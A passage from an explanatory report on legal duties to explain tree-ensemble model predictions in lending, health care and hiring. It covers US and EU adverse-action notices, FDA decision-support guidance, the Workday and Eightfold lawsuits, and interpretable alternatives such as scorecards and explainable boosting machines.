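The directive matters most when a loan officer reviewed the full file before refusing credit. The applicant may then have no right to an explanation under the GDPR or the AI Act, but can still ask under Article 18(8) how the score affected the decision and how the officer assessed the rest of the file.

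American law has one practical advantage for applicants, which is that the lender must send the reasons, or an offer to provide them, after every refusal. European applicants have to ask for the explanation, and many people who have just been refused a loan will not ask.

### How a notice fails

A lender in a hurry might explain the refusal with a standard phrase. Most of the phrases below come from the sample forms or resemble ones that Regulation B rules out.

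| Reason given | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "You did not meet our lending standards" | It names no factor |
| "Your score was below our minimum" | It reports the result and leaves out what caused it |
| "Excessive obligations in relation to income" | The model measures the share of a card limit used. It never compares debts with income |
| "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" | The model ignores the size of the loan |
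| "Income below our minimum requirement" | The model has no minimum income. Two of the four kinds of low-income applicant pass |

The first two are generic. They would suit any refused applicant, so they give none of them anything to correct or improve.

The other three sound specific but are false. Two of this model's three features have no accurate match on the standard checklist, Form C-1, because it has no entry for card utilisation and its entry for low income refers to the amount requested. Someone told that their income was insufficient for the loan might reapply for half the amount and get the same score. A larger ensemble will have many more features that the form's designers did not anticipate, so the lender should write its own wording for each feature before using the model.

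A reason can also be accurate but impossible to check. "Missed payment in the past 12 months" doesn't identify the account or the month. If the record came from a credit bureau, the FCRA entitles the applicant to a free copy of the bureau's report and to dispute mistakes in it. If it came from the lender's own records, the applicant has no bureau report to consult, even if the record is wrong, perhaps because a clerk entered a payment under the wrong account number. Regulation B requires reasons to be specific and accurate but does not expressly require lenders to provide the evidence behind them. A lender can easily solve the problem by adding the date and account.

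Reasons that applicants can't check are more worrying when the data come from outside the usual credit file. An applicant can compare a stated income with a payslip, but has no obvious way to verify a category that a data broker assigned to their shopping. For information from an outside source other than a credit bureau, the sample form offers only a right to request, within 60 days, the nature of the information.

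### How lenders and credit bureaus have responded

It is hard to tell from public documents how lenders that use tree ensembles choose the reasons they give for refusing credit. The CFPB wrote in its circulars that "some creditors" used complex algorithms and post-hoc explanations, but it did not name lenders that used tree ensembles or estimate how common such lenders were. Boosted trees have been accurate in tests on credit records, which gives lenders a reason to adopt them, but those tests don't show which lenders have done so or what reasons refused applicants receive.

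SCHUFA, by contrast, has simplified its score. The redesigned score runs from 100 to 999 points and uses 12 criteria, such as the age of a person's oldest credit card and any record of payment problems. Consumers can add up the points from each criterion to check the total. This answers much of the criticism that German courts made of SCHUFA's earlier replies, because the points show how much each criterion counts relative to the others.

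A sum of separate points also makes American-style reasons easy to produce. No two features share a deduction, as they do in tree 2, so a lender could compare a person's points on each criterion directly with a reference group's. But a published points table explains only SCHUFA's score. A bank that combines the score with income and other features in its own ensemble still has to explain the ensemble's result. Under the directive, the consumer makes the request to the lender, so a lender that buys any bureau's score will need enough information from the bureau to answer it.

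## Explaining predictions in health care

A hospital that scores a patient usually has no duty to give the patient reasons for the score, whereas a lender that refuses a loan must give reasons to the applicant. Most health-specific rules direct information about a model to clinicians and hospitals, on the assumption that a professional will weigh the output before acting on it. The duties also depend on how an organisation uses the prediction. A doctor may read a risk score in a patient's record, a regulator may class the software as a medical device, or an insurer may use the prediction to decide whether to pay for treatment, in which case the patient has the strongest claim to reasons.

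### Tree ensembles in hospitals

Prescience is a gradient-boosted model that warns anaesthetists of hypoxaemia, or dangerously low blood oxygen. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues described it in *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (2018). They trained it on minute-by-minute records from more than 50,000 operations. It estimates the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will fall to 92% or lower in the next five minutes, and shows which features raise or lower that risk.

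Five anaesthetists assessed recorded operations with and without Prescience, and predicted hypoxaemia better with it. The researchers estimated that if anaesthetists now anticipate 15% of these events, they could anticipate 30% with the system. Because the test used recordings, it could not show whether fewer patients would develop hypoxaemia. The anaesthetists received the score and the explanation together, so the score alone might account for the improvement.

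The University of Pennsylvania's hospitals used a random forest to warn staff of severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock*, Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues (2019) trained the model on about 162,000 patients and tested it on 10,448 others. It identified 26% of the cases, and 29% of its alerts were correct. Once the alerts went live, staff ordered slightly more blood tests and fluids and moved patients to intensive care sooner, but deaths did not fall significantly.

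A boosted model for intensive care had much better figures. Hyland, Faltys and colleagues reported in *Early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care unit using machine learning* (2020) that it predicted 90% of episodes of circulatory failure in data from a Swiss hospital, with 82% identified more than two hours ahead. But they tested it on past records. As the Pennsylvania result illustrates, an alert can be informative and still not save lives, because staff may already suspect the problem or have no better treatment to offer.

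### Risk scores in American health records

Since January 2025, American developers of certified health-record software have had to supply 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they offer, such as a sepsis alert. These cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks and training data, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Users must be able to read them in plain language, on screen or through a link (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024).

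That duty ends on 28 December 2026, when HTI-5, a deregulatory rule the health department published on 28 October, takes effect (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). The rule removes the source attributes for predictive tools and the duty to manage the tools' risks, which includes checking whether a model's performance has drifted (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

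The department justified the removal by saying that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" during care and that compliance discouraged investment. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital committees that buy tools and check their safety, and the evidence about busy clinicians has little bearing on those committees. A hospital that wants the same information after December will have to require it in the purchase contract.

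The source attributes never explained an individual score. If a sepsis model rated a patient at high risk, the doctor could find out what kind of patients the model was trained on, but not whether this patient's pulse or white-cell count had raised the score. So the repeal makes it harder for hospitals to judge a tool, but it doesn't remove any right to an explanation of a particular prediction.

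### When a clinician can review the basis

Another American rule does apply to individual predictions. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" of the software's recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them.

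*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends that developers identify the software's inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and give the clinician relevant information about the particular patient, including any missing data. This advice applies regardless of how complex the software is or whether its workings are proprietary.

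One of the FDA's examples is a program, similar to many tree ensembles, that was trained on 100,000 cases and suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its labelling states its purpose, users and patients, but clinicians cannot see which items from the record it used or "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". They also lack details about the composition of the training and validation data. The FDA would treat this program as a device.

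A developer with a 500-tree model could answer the objection about key variables by showing feature attributions for each patient. The guidance does not specify a test for whether the variables shown are the ones the model relied on. A careful developer would still check this, because a misleading attribution would hardly let a clinician review the real basis for a prediction.

An explanation does not help when a decision is urgent, because the FDA assumes that clinicians have no time to study it. The agency also worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, because this bias grows under time pressure.

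| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Detects sepsis or stroke from patient data and raises an alarm | Device |

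The boundary between these cases is still vague. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency did not settle when a decision counts as time-critical. But the FDA lists a sepsis alert like Pennsylvania's as a device, and Prescience would fail on two counts, since it analyses a stream of monitor readings and warns of danger within minutes.

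The test gives developers of tools for non-urgent decisions a reason to explain them, because doing so can exempt the tools from device regulation. It does not require anyone to explain a tool for urgent decisions to the clinician, let alone the patient. The developer of such a tool has to satisfy the FDA's device rules instead.

### European duties to hospitals and patients

Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), software intended to diagnose disease or predict its course is a medical device. If doctors use its output to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it is in class IIa or higher, and an outside body must normally assess it. The manufacturer must give the user, normally a hospital, instructions that describe the device in general, including its purpose, performance and remaining risks.

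The AI Act adds further duties because a device that needs outside assessment is also a high-risk AI system. According to *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, the provider must document the system's logic and performance, and tell deployers how to interpret its outputs and oversee it. These duties apply later than those for credit scoring. In *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, Mills (2026) gives August 2028 as the deadline for AI in regulated products.

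Article 86 of the act gives affected people a right to an explanation, but only for the uses listed in Annex III. The list includes systems for triaging emergency patients but not medical devices in general. A patient whom software places at the back of an emergency queue might therefore have a right to an explanation. Article 86 would not give that right to a hospital ward patient whose sepsis was missed by software.

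The GDPR can fill this gap only if the decision is solely automated, and hospitals rarely let software treat patients unsupervised. A hospital that did would need the explicit consent or special law that Article 22 requires for health data. Hospitals commonly process records on the legal ground that the processing is necessary for medical care, but that ground is not enough for such a decision.

A patient whose doctor used a score still has the ordinary right of access to personal data. This right should normally cover a score held in the record, and it lets the patient find errors in the underlying data. However, it does not by itself entitle the patient to know how a model turned those data into the score.

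### Decisions on insurance cover

Patients can contest insurers' decisions, so the law on health insurance is more like the law on credit. American employer health plans have long had to give the specific reasons for refusing a claim. If a plan relied on an internal rule or protocol, it must supply the text or offer a free copy. If it considered the treatment medically unnecessary, it must explain the clinical judgement as applied to the patient's circumstances, or offer to do so free of charge.

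To meet that last requirement, the insurer needs to give a medical reason why this patient does not need this treatment, which is close to the justification that Górski wants European law to demand. Saying that a model gave the request a low score would not be enough. Nor would a list of feature attributions, because "age: −0.4" is not a clinical judgement.

Several states have also restricted who may refuse care:

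- In California, since January 2025, only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. An AI tool may assist, but it must take account of the patient's own history and may not rely only on data about groups.
- In Texas, since September 2025, firms that review treatment requests may not use an automated system to make a refusal, even in part.
- In Arizona, since July 2026, an insurer's medical director must personally review such a refusal and use independent judgement.

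These laws mainly guarantee a human decision, and they generally do not apply to plans that employers fund themselves. A human decision can also involve little review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process.

Review by clinicians can change many outcomes. Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing AI-assisted approval of treatments in six states. Nonalgorithmic cites press reports that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). It is unclear from these figures whether the AI was wrong in those cases or had referred to them only the ones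 it was uncertain about, and the type of model is not public.

In Europe, an insurer that automatically refuses a claim because of a diagnosis cannot justify the decision as necessary for a contract, as a lender might, because the decision uses health data. Even if the patient has explicitly consented or a suitable law allows the decision, the insurer must explain to the patient how it used the data.

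Annex III of the AI Act lists systems for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services. It does not plainly cover a private insurer's refusal to pay for an operation. Article 86 could therefore give a claim to someone whose premium rises because of a score, but not to someone whose insurer refuses to pay for surgery.

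### Why asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a simpler program trained on the same data produced readable rules. One rule was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

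The pattern in the data was real because hospitals knew that asthma patients were in danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. Suppose that 15% of asthma patients would die with ordinary care but only 5% die in intensive care, while 11% of other patients die. The records contain only the 5% and 11% death rates, so a model trained on them predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma. If a hospital relied on the model and sent asthma patients home, they would lose the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

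The researchers decided the neural networks were too risky to use on patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but they could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using records of 14,199 patients. They used an additive model, which gives each feature its own readable curve, and built the curves from small boosted trees. The asthma effect appeared again, as did lower predicted risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Doctors could remove or redraw a suspect curve without retraining the whole model.

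The readable additive model was at least as accurate as a random forest. It assigned a higher risk to the patient who died than to the one who survived in about 86% of pairs, compared with about 85% for the random forest.

A post-hoc explanation might also have exposed the problem. In a 500-tree model, feature attributions for asthma patients would probably have shown asthma lowering their scores. But someone with medical knowledge would still have had to look at them and recognise that treatment caused the effect. The attribution would have described the model correctly, but it would have been dangerous as medical advice, because a patient or a hurried doctor who read "asthma: lower risk" might have felt reassured.

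### Whether validation matters more

Some researchers think explanations should matter less in medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They had good evidence that it did work, and London argued that they should also judge models by the evidence that they work.

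Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that a doctor cannot tell from a post-hoc explanation whether a particular prediction is right. People tend to supply their own story that makes sense to them, so an explanation could make a wrong prediction more convincing. The three researchers recommended thoroughly validating models both in the hospital where they were developed and elsewhere.

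The asthma case is the best reply to this argument, at least if validation means testing a model on more records. Other hospitals also send asthma patients to intensive care, so the misleading rule would improve the model's accuracy on their records too. The model would therefore pass the test, and someone would still have to read the rule to find the danger.

The comparison with aspirin is more persuasive when a model has been tested in a clinical trial. A trial that randomly assigned patients to care with or without the model could reveal harm from sending asthma patients home, although some of them might die before it did. Few predictive tools go through such trials. The Pennsylvania model was tested on new patients and in a before-and-after comparison, which is more testing than many tools get. The test on new patients alone would not have shown that deaths would stay about the same.

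Validation and explanation reveal different faults. A hospital needs trials or careful monitoring to learn whether a tool helps patients, and experts need to inspect the model for patterns that will fail once doctors act on its scores. The case for showing doctors an explanation with every prediction is weaker and depends on whether the explanations improve their decisions.

Another reply does not depend on accuracy. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) argued that leaving out explanations threatens core ethical values in medicine, including patients' ability to make informed choices. A patient who is denied an operation wants to know why, and cannot use the model's average performance to contest the decision.

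### What clinicians do with feature attributions

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025), Hur and colleagues tested SHAP, a widely used method of feature attribution, on 63 surgeons and physicians. The doctors read six cases about ordering blood before surgery and made a decision before and after seeing the software's advice. The advice came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with the chart and a written clinical explanation.

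The researchers measured how far each doctor moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision)

A surgeon who first plans to order two units of blood, sees advice to order four and settles on three has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.50 for advice alone, 0.61 with the chart and 0.73 with the chart and text. Trust and satisfaction rose in the same order. Doctors evidently got more from attributions when they were translated into clinical language, which matters for any hospital planning to display the chart without the text.

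This measure counts agreement with the advice, even when the advice is wrong. A doctor who fully follows a mistaken recommendation scores 1. The study therefore shows that explanations make advice more persuasive, but it cannot show whether they lead to better treatment.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. A deliberately biased model, for example one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. The loss was 9.1 points when explanations showed the model relying on irrelevant details, an improvement small enough to be due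 to chance.

Those explanations were highlighted areas on chest X-rays. A list of named features might make it easier to notice that a model relies too heavily on age, but Hur and colleagues did not test this. A hospital that relies on explanations to help doctors catch errors should include some wrong predictions when it tests them, and record how many the doctors reject.

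## Explaining decisions in hiring

American lenders must tell refused borrowers why, but American employers have no general duty to give rejected candidates reasons. EU law entitles candidates to more explanation, though usually only if they ask. Hiring decisions are also harder to explain than loan decisions, because a job candidate often loses to other candidates rather than falling short of a fixed cut-off. Explaining only the candidate's own score then leaves out part of the reason.

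### From sourcing to rejection

| Stage | What software may do | What a recruiter may do |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Search databases for people who might suit the job | Choose whom to contact |
| Ranking | Score the applications and sort them | Decide how far down the list to read |
| Screening | Reject applications below a cut-off | Read the rest and choose whom to interview |
| Rejection | Send the message | Confirm or overrule the result |

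Some of this software is at issue in a lawsuit against Workday, whose products are used by more than 11,500 organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) lists the three disputed features. Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with the job posting. Candidate Skills Match grades each match as strong, good, fair or low, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Workday says that employers can switch such features off or ignore them.

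A ranking can determine a candidate's outcome even if the software never rejects anyone. If 200 people apply and a recruiter reads only the top 40 applications, nobody looks at the other 160. People whom the software overlooks at the sourcing stage are even worse off, because they may never learn of the vacancy.

LinkedIn has published one of the few detailed accounts of tree ensembles in recruitment. In 2018 and 2019 its engineers described replacing the linear model in its recruiter search tool with gradient-boosted trees, which could pick up combinations of features. They trained the trees on pairs of candidates from the same search, aiming to rank highest the people most likely to receive a recruiter's message and reply favourably. A high rank therefore reflected a candidate's likely interest as well as their suitability. LinkedIn may have changed the system since.

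Outsiders know very little about the models in most other commercial products. The court order describes what Workday's tools do but not what type of model they use. The complaint in a second lawsuit, against the hiring-software company Eightfold, describes a large language model and deep learning. The number of candidates scored by tree ensembles is therefore unknown. An employer that buys such a tool may not know what type of model it uses either, and will need the vendor's help to explain a result.

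### What a candidate can obtain in the EU

Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" alongside automatic refusals of online credit. A candidate whom software rejects on its own therefore has a good argument that Article 22 applies. The 160 candidates whose applications nobody read have a slightly weaker argument, because the employer can reply that a recruiter chose to stop at 40. But under the official guidelines, a genuine human decision should involve considering the candidate's data, and the recruiter never considered theirs, so the candidates probably have the better case.

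The employer would then need one of Article 22's exceptions. The guidelines accept that a company with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need automated sifting to draw up a shortlist. An employer with 200 applications would struggle to use this argument, because a recruiter spending five minutes on each could read them all in about 17 hours.

Any candidate can request access to their own data, which should normally include a score, a grade or a recruiter's written comments. If the decision was solely automated, the employer must also explain how it used the data to reach the result. It does not have to hand over other candidates' files. If a recruiter made the decision with the help of a high-risk system, the candidate may instead have a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act.

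The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, announced in *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy* (November 2026) that its coordinated enforcement action for 2027 will cover automated decisions in recruitment. Each authority decides whether to join. Those that do will examine candidate screening tools, particularly how well employers respect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access.

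The action creates no new rights, but it may produce information that individual candidates cannot get. For example, an authority can ask an employer how many applications it rejected without anyone opening them, and compare the answer with the software's logs.

### Notice, audit and explanation in the United States

Most American rules on hiring software provide for notices or bias audits. A notice tells candidates that an employer uses the software. A bias audit compares the software's results for different groups. Neither gives candidates the reasons for their own results.

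Suppose the 200 applicants are 120 men and 80 women, and the employer interviews 30 of the men and 10 of the women. The selection rates are 25% and 12.5%, and an auditor would divide the lower by the higher to get an impact ratio of 0.5. That ratio is a warning sign, but none of the 70 rejected women can learn from it whether she would have got an interview from a fairer tool. Even if the ratio were 1, a woman could not use it to find out whether the software had misread her CV.

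| Rules | Notice | Bias audit | Individual explanation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes | Yes, every year | No | In force |
| Illinois, amended Human Rights Act | Yes | No | No | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado, AI act of 2024 | Yes | No, but the employer must assess the risk of discrimination | Yes, the principal reasons for a rejection | Court suspended enforcement in April 2026 |
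| California, privacy regulations | Yes | No | Yes, on request | Compliance due from 1 January 2027 |

Before using an automated hiring tool, an employer in New York City must have it independently audited, publish the results and give candidates 10 business days' notice. The notice must also state which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, so candidates learn its general criteria. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, and that the city has since begun its own investigations and issued its first fines. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

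Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and requires them to disclose that they use it in hiring. An older Illinois law on video interviews goes slightly further. Employers that use AI to analyse the recordings must explain beforehand how it works and what kinds of characteristics it evaluates.

Colorado's act came closest to the rules on credit. A rejected candidate would have received the principal reasons, including how far the system contributed to them, and a chance to correct wrong data and appeal. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the act, and the US Justice Department joined the case. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, a federal court suspended enforcement on 27 April until it could rule on xAI's request for an injunction. The parties had told the court that the legislature might replace or amend the act before it took effect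 on 30 June, so candidates and employers in Colorado can't rely on the 2024 text without checking the current statute.

California has two easily confused sets of rules. One set, under its employment discrimination law, is already in force, and Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* notes that it may make a software vendor liable as the employer's agent. It also requires employers to keep data from automated systems for four years, which helps candidates who sue but doesn't give other candidates an explanation.

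Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, a candidate may ask what an automated decision tool was for, how it processed their data to produce its output, and how the business used that output in the decision. The business may withhold trade secrets. Section 7200 of the regulations, as the agency adopted them in 2025, requires businesses already using such tools to comply by 1 January 2027, though some summaries give a later date that year. A business must also let candidates opt out of automated decisions, unless it uses the tool only to assess their ability to do the job and the tool works without unlawful discrimination.

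These rights apply only where technology replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision. They do not apply to an employer if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. California's test is therefore close to the EU's, and the 160 unread applications raise the same question under both.

### The discrimination case against Workday

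Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used its software. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday argues that its customers make the decisions, and that its software does not recommend candidates or screen them out. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The court pointed out that software can be part of a decision even if it cannot reject anyone automatically.

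In June 2026 the court also let claims under California law proceed. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, a vendor may be liable for what it does in California even if the applicants and the jobs are elsewhere.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and opposed the plaintiffs' request to form nationwide classes, which could include millions of applicants. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs reported the same results from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not, according to Bot Mutiny. The court has not ruled on these arguments.

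The first of these arguments is hard for candidates to answer because they can hardly prove that a score existed if they were never told about it. The case has already helped a little, since the plan for contacting applicants called for Workday to give an outside administrator a list of the employers that had used its AI features.

The plaintiffs rely on disparate impact, a form of discrimination that does not require intent. They must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity. This could reveal test results, scores by group and details of how the features work. But Workday says the data exchanged so far contain no ages. If so, even comparing the groups may be impossible. Even if the plaintiffs win, individual members may not learn why a particular employer turned them down.

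### The attempt to treat candidate scores as consumer reports

The case against Eightfold could give individuals more. Its software gives candidates a "Match Score" from 0 to 5 for their likelihood of success. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) lists factors the score is said to combine, including overlapping skills, progression in job titles, seniority and similarity to high-performing employees. Kistler and Bhaumik allege in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that Eightfold also collects data from outside the application, such as social media profiles, and that employers often discard low-ranked candidates without reading their applications.

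They argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, like a credit bureau, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). Eightfold replies that it only supplies software for employers' internal use. It denies compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The source of the data may therefore matter a great deal, because a tool that only compares a CV with a vacancy looks less like a credit bureau than one that adds information the candidate never supplied.

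The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supported a broad reading of the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 2024 but withdrew that guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw. The case against Eightfold began in a California state court in January 2026 and moved to federal court in March. The latest reported step is Eightfold's July 2026 reply brief supporting its request to dismiss the claims.

If the FCRA applies, an employer that plans to reject a candidate on the basis of a report must first send them a copy of it and a summary of their rights, then wait a reasonable time. If it still decides against them, it must send an adverse action notice. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) describes this sequence. The candidate would have a chance to correct a mistake while the job was still open, whereas a refused borrower normally hears about one only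 after the refusal.

The candidate might still not learn how the score was calculated. The FCRA's ranked list of key factors applies to credit scores, and a prediction of success at work is not one. The act also says that reporting agencies need not disclose information about "risk scores or predictors" when consumers ask for their files. If the plaintiffs won, candidates would probably see their data and perhaps the score, but not the weight of each feature.

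### The candidate in 41st place

The employer with 200 applications might rank them with a tree ensemble and interview the top 40. If the 40th candidate scores 72 points and the 41st scores 71, the cut-off is 72, although nobody chose that number in advance. If anyone in the top 40 had withdrawn before the invitations went out, the 41st candidate would have had an interview without any change to their application.

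A feature attribution for this candidate would not show why the score was too low for this vacancy. That depends on the comparison. Suppose the attribution gives each candidate points for skills, experience and a test:

| | Skills | Experience | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate in 41st place | 30 | 24 | 17 | 71 |
| Average of all 200 applicants | 24 | 17 | 14 | 55 |
| Candidate in 40th place | 28 | 21 | 23 | 72 |
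| Average of places 31 to 40 | 31 | 22 | 21 | 74 |
| Average of all 40 interviewed | 34 | 27 | 22 | 83 |

Compared with all applicants, the candidate did better on everything. An American lender may choose its reasons by this kind of comparison, but here it would produce none. Compared with the 40 people interviewed, the candidate did worse on everything. Compared with the person in 40th place, only the test counted against the candidate.

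The comparison with places 31 to 40 is probably the most useful. It shows that, relative to people who narrowly succeeded, the test lowered the candidate's score by 4 points and skills lowered it by 1, while experience was a strength. A comparison with one person depends too much on who that person is, and it exposes their results. An average over ten people largely avoids both problems, although with only five candidates even an average could reveal an individual's results.

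Some ranking models produce scores that mean nothing in isolation. When a model learns from pairs of candidates, a common formula for the probability that candidate i should rank above candidate j is

P(i above j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

where sᵢ and sⱼ are their scores. Scores of 1.2 and 0.9 give a probability of 57%, and so do 101.2 and 100.9, because only the gap matters. "Your score was 0.9" would therefore tell a candidate nothing. For boosted trees, a computer can find the gap exactly by comparing the leaves that the two candidates reach in each tree and adding up the differences. The starting value is the same for both and cancels out.

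Tied scores cause a different problem. According to AI CERTs, Eightfold's scores rise in steps of half a point, so only 11 scores are possible. Suppose an employer has 40 interviews to offer, 30 candidates score 4.5 or more, and 25 score exactly 4. Ten of those 25 will get interviews, and the score cannot determine which. If the software lists tied candidates by application date, that date may be the true reason for a rejection. An attribution could accurately explain why the candidate scored 4 but would omit that reason.

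Without a tie, the employer could write to the candidate in 41st place:

> We received 200 applications. Our software ranked them and we interviewed the top 40. No recruiter read the others. You came 41st with 71 points, and the lowest score we interviewed was 72. Compared with the ten candidates ranked just above you, you had more relevant experience but a lower test result. Two more points on the test would have got you an interview, if everyone else's results had stayed the same. The cutoff may be higher or lower for the next vacancy. If any of your details are wrong, or you would like a recruiter to read your application, please reply by Friday.

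The deadline matters more in hiring than in lending. A lender that finds a mistake can usually still grant the loan, but an employer that has filled its only vacancy can't offer the candidate the same job.

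## Choosing between a simpler model and an explained ensemble

The lender, hospital and employer in the earlier sections each had to explain an existing model. An organisation that must explain its decisions can also consider how it will do so when it chooses a model. It can replace the ensemble with an interpretable model, constrain the ensemble so that its scores move in sensible directions as inputs change, compress it into a single tree, or keep it and compute post-hoc explanations.

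### Scorecards and single trees

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each feature and adds them up, so anyone can check the total. Lenders usually derive the points from logistic regression, which models the log-odds of repayment as a weighted sum of the features. A plain weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with income, so developers often divide income into bands and give each band its own points.

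A scorecard normally treats each feature separately, whereas a single tree can penalise a missed payment more heavily when income is low. But trees are unstable, and ordinary training fixes each split before looking for the next. Newer programs instead search for the best small tree as a whole. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 interpretable methods, including one of these programs, on 216 data sets. Methods designed to keep a model sparse took much longer to train. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method reliably outperformed the others, so a lender has to try several on its own data.

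### Additive models built from boosted trees

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up contributions like a scorecard, but its training program finds the bands. The model that exposed the asthma pattern in pneumonia records was an early relative. An EBM's score is

F(x) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

where β₀ is the starting value, fⱼ is the contribution of feature j alone, and fⱼₖ is a correction for a chosen pair of features. The program uses boosting, but in the first stage each small tree may split on only one feature. It goes through the features in turn, many times over, with a low learning rate. It then adds together all the trees that use income, which leaves one number for each income band. In the second stage it fits the pair corrections in the same way. Researchers sometimes switch the pairs off to save computing time, which may understate how accurate the model can be,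 as *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) acknowledges of its own tests.

An EBM can still be large. One with 20 features of 100 bands each and ten pair tables of 20 by 20 cells has 6,000 entries, although scoring one applicant uses only 30 of them. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) uses the number of components like these as a rough measure of how much work it takes to audit a model. According to the paper, a table entry and a tree leaf are not equivalent, and timing people as they audit a model would give a better measure.

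### The loan model as a simple sum

Tree 2 of the loan model combines missed payments with income, so a purely additive score cannot copy it exactly. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the additive score closest to the original by least squares starts everyone at 0.4, then adds or subtracts 0.6 for card use, 0.55 for the payment record and 0.4 for income.

| Card use | Missed payment | Income | Three-tree score | Additive score | Penalty points |
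|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60% | Yes | Under €30,000 | −1.3 | −1.15 | 4 |
| Over 60% | Yes | €30,000 or more | −0.2 | −0.35 | 3 |
| 60% or less | Yes | Under €30,000 | −0.1 | +0.05 | 3 |
| Over 60% | No | Under €30,000 | +0.1 | −0.05 | 2 |
| Over 60% | No | €30,000 or more | +0.6 | +0.75 | 1 |
| 60% or less | Yes | €30,000 or more | +1.0 | +0.85 | 2 |
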